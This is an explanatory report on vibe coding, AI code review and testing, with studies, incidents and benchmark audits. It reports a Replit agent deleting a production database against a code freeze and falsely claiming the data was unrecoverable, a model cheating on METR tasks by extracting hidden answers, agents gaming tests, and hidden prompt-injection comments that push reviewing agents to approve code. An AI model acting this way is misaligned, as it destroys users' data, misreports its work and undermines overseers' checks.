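Founders take a bigger risk because they sell the result. In March 2025 a founder with no technical background announced that his paid service, Enrichlead, contained "zero hand written code". Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Vibe Coding* that intruders overran it within 48 hours. The service's access keys were in code that every visitor's browser downloaded, and people could get around the paywall. He soon shut the service down.

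Professionals can read the code but increasingly choose not to. The programmer Peter Steinberger described running about a hundred Codex agents at once on one project without reading what they wrote. In 2025, Willison had a rule that he wouldn't commit code he couldn't explain. A little over a year later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even for live systems.

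He trusts Claude Code with routine jobs, such as fetching records from a database and returning them in a standard format, and has it write tests as well. He compares this to working at a large company, where people use another team's image-resizing service without first reading its code. They read the instructions, try the service and look at the code only if something breaks. But he thinks the comparison is weak in one respect, because Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no reputation to protect. Another difference is that somebody on the other team has probably read the service's code, while perhaps nobody has read the agent's.

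Willison worries that every time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

### What real sessions show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions between coding agents and open-source developers. The developers had chosen to install Entire, a tool that saves each session and records which lines of the final code came from the agent. The collection was first released in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

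The researchers sorted the sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. To count security flaws, they ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after every commit.

| Coding mode | Share of sessions | Flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | Flaws fixed per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vibe coding (agent wrote at least 99%) | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
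| Collaborative (agent wrote some, but under 99%) | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Human-only (agent wrote none) | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In human-only sessions, the agent still helped with tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. The share of vibe coding rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the latest months.

Vibe-coded commits introduced nearly four times as many flaws per line as human-only commits. After subtracting the flaws that commits fixed, vibe coding added 0.39 flaws per thousand lines. Human-only coding added 0.08, and collaborative coding, in which developers shared the writing with an agent, added about the same, at 0.07.

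There are two reasons not to take the fourfold gap literally. First, a third of the findings came from one Semgrep rule, which flags build scripts that refer to outside code by a label that the code's owner can later move to a different version. That is a real weakness, but a much less serious one than a login page anyone can get past. Second, developers may give agents different kinds of projects from those they write themselves.

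Commit size may matter too. The rate for all modes together was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that is a simple pooled rate, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, despite making up 41% of sessions, so the other commits must have been much larger. If some of those contained long data files or machine-generated text, which give Semgrep little to flag, the human-only rate would look lower than it should.

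Users objected to the agent's work surprisingly often. In Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back on another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The rates were similar in all three modes, so people who let the agent write everything still argued with it about half the time. (A language model classified the prompts, and its judgement of whether a prompt was pushback matched the researchers' on 79% of a test set.)

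But people can push back without reading any code. Users can see that a button is in the wrong place just by looking at the screen. Work on the visible parts of applications had one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%. Users can't tell from the screen, however, that strangers can download the customer list.

Developers also kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, committing about 65% of the lines it wrote, compared with 56% in collaborative sessions. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the agent's code suited the task better or because the developers were less careful. Vibe coding cost more, with median model fees of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for collaborative work.

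### Security flaws in live applications

Deng and colleagues audited 200 live web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They ran four automated audits on each application, then had an agent try harmless attacks on the live site. A flaw counted only if two of the researchers agreed it was exploitable. They confirmed at least one flaw in 91% of the applications and 1,186 flaws in total, about two-thirds of which they rated high or critical in severity.

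In one application, the login code looked up the visitor's email address and logged them in without checking the password. According to a comment, the check still had to be added and the program should log people in "for now". The owner could have tested this page many times without noticing the flaw, unless she tried a wrong password or read the comment, because her own password appeared to work. Unfinished work of this kind accounted for 50 flaws, 90% of them high or critical in severity.

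Another 100 flaws came from repairs that removed a visible error by weakening a protection. When one application had trouble with its login service, the repair added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The problem would look solved to someone who judged the application only by its results.

Reading the code wouldn't have caught every flaw. The researchers attribute 63% of the flaws to missing knowledge, meaning that the agent or the user didn't recognise what the application needed to be secure. A non-programmer could read such code carefully and still miss the problem.

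The audit did not include handwritten applications for comparison. Four automated auditors and two experts would probably find something wrong with many of those too, so the 91% doesn't show how much worse unread AI code is. Telling the agent to write software ready for real users reduced the flaws but did not eliminate them.

An analysis by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, does compare AI code with human code. Michels and colleagues report that it examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in those written with AI, against 6.45 in the others. Security problems were 1.57 times as common in the AI pull requests. But CodeRabbit identified AI code by the labels developers had left on it, so some of the "human" pull requests may have contained AI code, which would narrow the gap. It also counted issues per pull request, so if the AI pull requests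 were longer, part of the gap would come from their length rather than their quality.

Together with SWE-chat, this result makes it likely that code written mostly by AI has more security flaws. Neither study shows how many of those flaws a careful reader would have removed.

### Maintenance

In his original post, Karpathy wrote that his code had grown beyond his usual comprehension and that he would have to read through it for a while to understand it. That does no harm in a weekend project, but it makes a program that people use for years harder to maintain, because somebody has to work out where to make each change.

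Siddeeq and colleagues found 19 comparable empirical studies with a position on long-term maintenance, and 15 were negative. They label the evidence weak because two studies were positive, and their rules require that label whenever studies point in opposite directions. The label understates how far the studies agree. A better reason for caution is that only 11 of the 39 sources that discuss long-term maintenance include measurements, and 17 contain only assertions.

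One study found that warnings from automatic checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%, and that both increases persisted even when the gain in speed faded. GitClear reported an often-quoted fourfold increase, approximately, in duplicated code. Its data run from 2021 to 2024, before coding agents were everyday products, so they provide little evidence about vibe coding.

### Two accidents

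The creator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said publicly that he hadn't written a single line of its code. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that the site's database lacked row-level security, the rules that decide which records each user may see. The omission exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords, and about 4.75 million records, according to Michels and colleagues.

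A reader looking for a bad line of code might have overlooked this, because the fault was a missing set of rules. Someone who knew that kind of database would have looked for them. A public security notice from 2025 had already described inadequate rules of the same kind in sites built with Lovable.

The deletion of a database on Replit, a platform where people build applications with an AI agent, happened differently. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, started blogging about using Replit on 12 July 2025, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He was building an application around a database of business contacts.

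Tom's Hardware reported that by the eighth day he was complaining of unwanted changes, overwritten code and made-up data, though he still liked the agent's ideas and writing. He told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. It also had an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the live database.

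When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be recovered. A model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of what went wrong, and the claim about the data was false. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's instructions described how to return an application, including its database, to an earlier state.

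The damage came from a command, so reading the application's code would not have prevented it. Someone who saw the command before it ran and understood it could have refused it. The freeze was only text in the agent's prompt, and the agent could still delete the database. Removing its access to the live data would have been safer than telling it not to touch anything.

### When unread code is good enough

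Many small tools would never be built if someone had to read their code. Suppose someone has an agent write a program to plan her vegetable garden. She would never have hired a programmer for that, and she will notice if the program puts two crops in one bed. Willison argues that people shouldn't need a computer science degree to automate tedious tasks. He also thinks experienced programmers learn what the models can do by vibe coding, and by March 2025 he had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments. One of the posts in Willison's *104 posts tagged “vibe-coding”* describes an app for presenting slides that he made the night before a talk.

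When he judges other people's software, he now looks for evidence that someone has used it, because an agent can produce a project with polished instructions and thorough tests in half an hour. He would rather have a vibe-coded tool that its maker has used every day for two weeks. Daily use is a good way to find mistakes that a user can see, but it might not have revealed the login page's missing password check.

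Three conditions make unread code much easier to tolerate.

Willison is happy for people to vibe code tools if the bugs would hurt only themselves, but calls it "grossly irresponsible" to build software for others this way. But an application intended for one user may still be open to everybody if it has a public web address. The security firm RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items that people had made or hosted with Lovable, Replit and two other services. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data.

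**No private data.** Private data includes passwords and access keys as well as personal records. A key to a paid service can also cost its owner money. Willison has seen stories of people who connected vibe-coded software to such a service with no spending limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges.

To undo an agent's mistakes easily, the owner needs a backup that the agent can't delete and has to know how to restore it. Lemkin could have restored his data but apparently didn't know it. Restoring a backup also doesn't help with a leak.

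A sandbox can enforce some of this without relying on the owner's judgement. Willison praises Claude Artifacts, an early tool for making small applications, because it ran them in a locked part of the browser where they could not connect to other sites. The restriction made serious harm unlikely but also ruled out applications that needed outside data.

The password-reset page fails the first two conditions, because anyone can open it and it controls access to people's accounts. A program that draws charts from anonymous counts on the programmer's own computer meets all three, as long as she keeps a copy of the counts. But people may later ask her to put the charts online and add customers' names. Someone would then need to read the code carefully, even if the program had worked perfectly until then.

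## What has happened to code review in professional teams?

In most professional teams, a person still approves changes before they are merged, though often without commenting, and AI reviewers now check many changes too. The most detailed evidence comes from one company, where pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Agents can probably take over much of the search for bugs. They are less able to replace the way review helps colleagues learn how a program works and notice when a change conflicts with something nobody wrote down.

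### What review was for

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces formal review to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM proposed inspecting code in planned stages. Researchers who later studied the practice at Microsoft identified four goals: finding defects, enforcing a common style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of changes to its program.

The consultancy Thoughtworks adds that comments on pull requests have been the main way senior engineers train juniors. Looney's *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die* says that approval by a second person also spreads responsibility and satisfies compliance rules. A bank, for example, may have to show an auditor that nobody can change its systems alone.

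One person did all of this by reading one diff. A colleague who reviewed the password-reset page might spot a missing expiry check, learn where the site keeps its mail code, show the junior author a better approach, and share the blame if the page failed.

Review did some of these jobs badly. Most review comments at Microsoft were about style, small improvements and what the code was meant to do, and a later paper concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Ankit Jain says in *How to Kill the Code Review* that even when people wrote all the code, pull requests sat for days and reviewers skimmed them. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, thinks the system kept working because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it.

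### More code than people can read

An often-cited study by SmartBear and Cisco found that reviewers do best with 200 to 400 lines at a time and get much worse after 60 to 90 minutes, according to *AI Code Review*. Kieran Klaassen, a developer, estimates that reviewing 200 lines takes 20 to 40 minutes, which is 300 to 600 lines an hour. These are rules of thumb, but 400 lines an hour is a reasonable middle value.

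The developer behind iximiuz Labs, a small software company, says he produced at least 50,000 lines of code in a month with agents. That is about 11,500 lines a week, which would take 29 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Reading 15,000 lines a week would take 37.5 hours, a full-time job. No reader could concentrate for that long, and two 90-minute sessions a day would cover only 6,000 lines a week.

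Most developers probably produce much less. At the company with the doubling target, a developer opened about 44 pull requests a month in April 2026, and the median one was 61 lines long. If all 44 were that size, they would total about 2,700 lines, or about seven hours of reading. The true total must be higher, because a few very large pull requests can contain more lines than dozens of small ones.

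Reading the code is only part of reviewing it. At Google, getting an average change through review takes about an hour of active attention, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). Doubling the number of changes can therefore overload a team even if each change is short.

People can still choose to read all the code an agent writes. The programmer Ayende says he read 30,000 lines of agent-written code himself and challenged decisions in it. At 400 lines an hour, reading that much would take 75 hours.

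### How one company's reviewers coped

At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found, pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold and the total 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
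| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Half of the pull requests got a silent approval all along, so nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. But reviewers didn't start working less. Since there were three times as many pull requests, people commented on about 1.7 times as many in total. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, while the number she approved silently roughly doubled. (A silent approval may follow a careful reading, since a good small change needs no comment.)

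The company merged roughly the same share of its pull requests as before, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. If reviewers had started letting through a lot of code that visibly broke the product, at least one of these figures should have shown it.

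Flat revert rates can't show much more than that. Before a revert happens, somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. A password reset page that tells strangers which email addresses have accounts still works for its users, so nobody would revert it. People also wouldn't revert code just because it was hard to understand. The number of reverts can also rise without the revert rate rising. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, but all pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

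Osmani reports worse results from a larger dataset that counts incidents. The analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that as teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and the share of pull requests merged without review rose by 31%. Faros sells products to companies with this problem, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. Still, its figures are a good reason not to treat a flat revert rate as proof that quality held up.

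At the company He and colleagues studied, people seem to have found AI-written code harder to review when they did review it. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

### Why reviewers skim

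In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations in what programmers write about their own work. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100, and then manually built a map of causes and effects with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

When people have more code to review, they read each change less closely. AI-written code also tends to look tidy and professional, so reviewers are less suspicious of it than they would be of code with a clumsy human mistake. And when an agent has written the code, there may be nobody to ask why it was written that way, so the reviewer has to work out the intention herself.

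These effects can reinforce one another. A reviewer who skims this week's changes understands the program less well next week, which makes the next review slower and less reliable.

Agarwal and colleagues present the map as a set of hypotheses. Their 3,100 documents include material from vendors, enthusiastic early adopters and possibly AI, so counting them would not show how common each view is. The map is most useful for explaining why experienced people disagree. One team can find that AI reviewers free its engineers to think about design, while another finds that everyone uses them as an excuse not to read the code.

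### How much code goes unreviewed elsewhere

A lot of AI code in public projects goes unreviewed, but studies disagree about how much. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people had made with AI and found that 79.0% of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with no established ownership of the code got less scrutiny than core developers, when they should get more.

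Agarwal and colleagues found a different trend in their own GitHub data. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had dropped to about 14%, the same as for code written by people.

Much of the disagreement depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

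In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, the share of pull requests in significant projects with a human reviewer other than the author ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. An average over all agents can therefore change simply because one becomes more popular.

A third problem is that agents may have drafted the reviews that people post. At a financial technology startup described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and an engineer checks the findings before posting the text under their own name. GitHub would record this as a human review, so the practice could account for some of the apparent return of human review in early 2026.

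LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 people in the US and Europe. Kerner (2026) reported the results for the news site VentureBeat in November. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code those agents had written.

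CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and profits if companies believe their reviewers are overwhelmed. But some of the answers don't help sell its product. In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. When asked what that involved, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. This is consistent with what happened at He and colleagues' company, where a person still approved most changes but commented on only about one in five.

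### Agents reviewing agents

AI review is already routine. Copilot alone has done more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, according to figures Osmani cites. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that over 12,000 organisations run Copilot's review automatically on every pull request.

Teams use automated review in different ways. According to AAIF, the monitoring company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and has an agent look only for reliability risks, such as a missing time limit that could cause an outage. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes letting a machine approve changes by itself. The company began with pull requests that changed only tests, but these were too few to save much time, so it extended the system to other low-risk changes.

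In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Julien Danjou says he hasn't read a full diff line by line in weeks. He has a group of agents check every pull request, each for a different kind of fault, and then makes a final check himself. He doesn't trust any single agent, because they all share a base model and therefore have the same blind spots. He defends the method by arguing that a reviewer only has to raise one suspicion worth investigating, whereas a programmer has to get everything right at once. He admits he can't prove that the group catches more than he would alone.

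### Can agents meet every goal of review?

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, thinks most human code review should end. He argues that agents can meet each goal of review at lower cost, and that asking people to review agents' code won't work because they can't keep up and so approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.

The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company somewhat support the second claim, but poor human review doesn't make an agent's review good. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on agents' success on SWE-bench, but fixing a reported bug is a different task from noticing an unreported one in someone else's change.

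His case is strongest on style. Formatting programs took over much of the style checking before language models existed, and agents can also check things like consistent naming.

Monperrus points out that an agent can look for defects by comparing every change with the whole program and its tests without getting tired. The main objection is that a model may overlook the same problem when writing code and when reviewing it. If it didn't consider, while writing the password reset page, that a stranger could use it to find out who has an account, it may not consider this during review either. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using several different models that must all agree, plus specialised models for security.

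How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of bugs, all three miss only 0.8% when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when they all miss the same bugs. Requiring all three to agree also blocks some good changes. If each reviewer wrongly and independently objects to 10% of good changes, together they block 27%. Real models will fall somewhere between independent and identical mistakes, and Monperrus doesn't estimate where.

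Practitioners haven't settled the matter either. Agarwal and colleagues cite one source claiming that CodeRabbit's tool catches about 82% of planted bugs, and another saying that automated review misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Their map leaves open what effect fully automated review has on quality and security.

Agents also bring a risk that human reviewers don't, because an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code to make the agent approve the change. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this.

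Sharing knowledge is harder to hand over to agents. Monperrus suggests having agents write explanations and update documentation whenever code merges, and expects the results to be better than a busy colleague's remarks. They may well be, but developers can skip them, while a reviewer had to look at the diff to do her job. Monperrus accepts that teams will still need mentoring and pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together. Thoughtworks recommends both, along with sessions in which a team goes through agent-written code so that everyone understands it. All of these take up some of the time saved by dropping review. Monperrus offers no separate argument about the fourth goal, keeping the team aware of changes.

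Danjou keeps his final check because people at his company know things they never recorded, such as that a customer left over an earlier version of a feature, or that someone agreed in a chat not to touch some part of the program before a release. Suppose the reset link must expire after an hour because someone promised a customer that on the phone. An agent reviewing the page would find nothing wrong with a link that lasts 24 hours.

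Monperrus also responds to a related objection about a program's overall design. He argues that such decisions belong in design documents and separate design meetings. He would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. That exception may cover many more changes than it seems to, because an agent can't flag a conflict with a requirement it doesn't know about. People may not be able to identify those changes either. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed deeper scrutiny.

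When people stop reviewing code, accountability can shift to whoever requested the change. LeadDev asked who is responsible when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was named by 48% of respondents, and the person who approved it by 14%. A company that made the requester responsible would have someone to blame, but would lose the protection of a second person checking the code before anything went wrong. Monperrus would keep a named human approver for legally regulated code.

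Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, consider approval meaningless if the approver doesn't understand the code. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose that AI laboratories have independent auditors pick important pieces of work and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. If nobody on the team can explain a piece of work, its development stops until somebody can. Unlike approval, these audits would test understanding directly, but no laboratory is known to have adopted them.

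Despite the title of his paper, Monperrus's position is fairly close to that of his critics. He wants people to review high-risk changes and new designs. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but he would send changes to payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that part of the program. Under either policy, a person should review the password-reset page because it controls access to accounts. They would disagree more about the hundreds of ordinary changes in between, where each change carries little risk and human review mainly kept the reviewer familiar with the program.

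### Open-source projects

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, often review work by strangers. A stranger can now produce a plausible contribution in minutes, but the maintainer still has to read it. Michels and colleagues recount that Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, after six years because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up so much time. But Stenberg has also praised skilled people who used AI to find serious flaws that earlier tools had missed.

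The Linux kernel developers accept AI-assisted contributions but require contributors to tag them. The Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions.

A tag shows reviewers what kind of mistakes to look for, and because AI use is allowed, contributors have less reason to hide it. But tagging depends on their honesty and leaves maintainers with just as much to read. Rust's ban could reduce the load if people obey it, but it is hard to enforce because a diff doesn't show whether its author read the code. Asking the contributor to explain the change would be a better test, as long as she doesn't get the answer from a chatbot.

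Other maintainers use coding agents to handle the large number of pull requests that these agents produce. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort through batches of incoming pull requests on his open-source projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time.

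## Can automated tests replace a person who understands the code?

Automated tests can replace much of the work of reading code when somebody has already specified in detail what the software should do. In May 2026, agents translated half a million lines of a popular program into another programming language, using a large existing test suite to find their mistakes. Most requests don't come with such a suite, so the agent often writes both the tests and the code. If it has misunderstood the request, both will be wrong in the same way. Even tests written by people pass a lot of work that experienced programmers would send back.

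### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for one set of inputs, on one machine, on one occasion.

Suppose a password-reset feature has ten yes/no settings, such as whether to send a text message as well as an email. These allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If each test uses one combination, twenty tests cover at most 2% of them.

The tests are more useful than that suggests, because a fault may depend on only a few settings. If the page breaks whenever text messages are on and a second login step is off, a quarter of all combinations will reveal the fault. Twenty combinations picked at random have a 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%, chance of including a particular arrangement of three settings. The chance falls to 47% for five settings and 2% for all ten. A modest test suite is therefore likely to find a fault that depends on a few settings, but likely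 to miss one that requires a specific arrangement of many.

The test also has to check the right thing. Monperrus suggests requiring a minimum level of test coverage, among other conditions, before merging a change. Coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, so a test that opens the reset page and ignores the result adds as much coverage as one that checks the result carefully.

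More tests don't help if they check for the wrong result. For example, the programmer might ask an agent to "allow three reset requests a day", meaning three per account, so that nobody can flood a customer with emails. The agent could take this to mean three per visitor and write code that counts requests by internet address. It could then write a test to confirm that the site refuses a fourth request from the same address. The test would pass, but a stranger with a hundred addresses could still send one customer 300 emails a day.

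A common way to check a test is to break the code on purpose and see whether the test fails. This test would pass that check even though it tests the wrong rule. A second agent might read the request correctly and write a better test, but it should probably not see the first agent's code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research showing that models can write much less accurate tests when their prompt contains incorrect code. A colleague who knew why the limit existed could spot the mistake from the test's name.

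### Passing tests and acceptable code

METR (2026) measured how often changes that pass the tests are good enough to merge. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 after engineers screened out problems with unfair tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

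The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%, so some of their decisions must reflect taste. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

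Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of these faults. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after comments. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would make the AI look worse by comparison. The study shows that passing these tests was poor evidence that an agent had written acceptable code, but given these limitations, it doesn't show that agents are unable to do so.

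The tests also often rejected correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

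The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. It means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers looked at 27 problems on which AI changes had failed the tests and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's and METR's results can both be right, since a change that fails an unfair test can still be bad.

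OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original fixes, which had been in their training data. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, after the best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 27.4% as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. Tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

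The audits may have missed many weak tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, and a problem whose tests accept almost any attempt wouldn't be among them. METR's maintainers examined changes that had passed the tests, where weak tests show up.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real pull requests. Programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after discussing it with colleagues. They work well for that, but are less reliable as the only check on somebody else's solution.

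### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass a good test without doing the work. The simplest way is to write code that always returns the answer the test expects. An agent that can edit the tests can weaken them, and one that can search the project's history may find the solution there. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions this way. Training that rewards any code that passes may encourage all these shortcuts.

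METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

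The model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several long tasks, which most affect where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Counting those attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

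METR had access to the model's reasoning and looked for cheating. A programmer who sees only that all the tests passed can't tell whether the model solved the problem or cheated.

### Stronger checks

Programmers have stopped reading code before. Ferris and Bonilla recall that in 1957 the programming language FORTRAN replaced large amounts of handwritten machine code with automatic translation. As checking every machine instruction became less practical, people turned to standard test suites, mathematical proofs and comparisons between translation programs. A programming language has exact rules against which a translation can be checked, but a coding agent often has to guess what an unclear request means. Somebody therefore has to define the correct result, in a form that depends on which of the stronger checks is used.

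An agent can't edit tests that are hidden from it, and it is harder to write code that fits only those tests. A person has to make sure that the tests follow the original requirement and not the agent's reading of it. Hidden tests would catch the mistake in the reset limit only if their author knew that the limit was per account.

In property-based testing, a person states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates thousands of inputs, looking for one that breaks it. For the reset page, the rule might be that no account gets more than three reset emails a day, wherever the requests come from. Random combinations of accounts and addresses would soon show that the agent's code breaks this rule. If 10,000 random cases all pass, she can be 95% confident that the rule fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such cases. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and the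 method checks only the rules that somebody thought of.

If an older version of the program exists, a computer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and report any differences, so nobody has to write down the expected results. A person still has to decide which differences are mistakes, because the old version has faults too. The comparison doesn't help with new features.

Formal proof is the only one of these checks that can cover every possible input. Someone writes the requirement as an exact logical statement, and a program verifies each step of a proof that the code satisfies it. An agent can write the proof, and nobody needs to read it, but a person has to understand the statement and its assumptions, for example that the server's clock is right. A proof that every password reset link expires after 24 hours doesn't help if somebody promised the customer one hour.

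A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, and the team watches for trouble before giving it to everyone. People have to choose what to measure and when to withdraw the change. A small trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including anyone it affects. Monitoring also won't reveal a link that lasts too long if nobody complains about it.

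### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also promotes his employer's product.

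The translation added just over a million lines, far more than one person could read in eleven days. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which on Linux contained more than 60,000 tests and made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The project had built the suite for the Zig version, so the agents hadn't written the tests their code had to pass. The tests were in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked with either version. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. He himself confirmed that the tests were really running.

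At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the old and new code side by side and monitored the agents' output. When he asked the agents to get all the parts of the program to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

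The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Every test had passed with at least two of them in place. One involved a step that the Zig version performed inside an internal check. Rust leaves such checks out of finished builds, so the step ran in the version developers use for debugging but not in the one users get. Another fault cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached.

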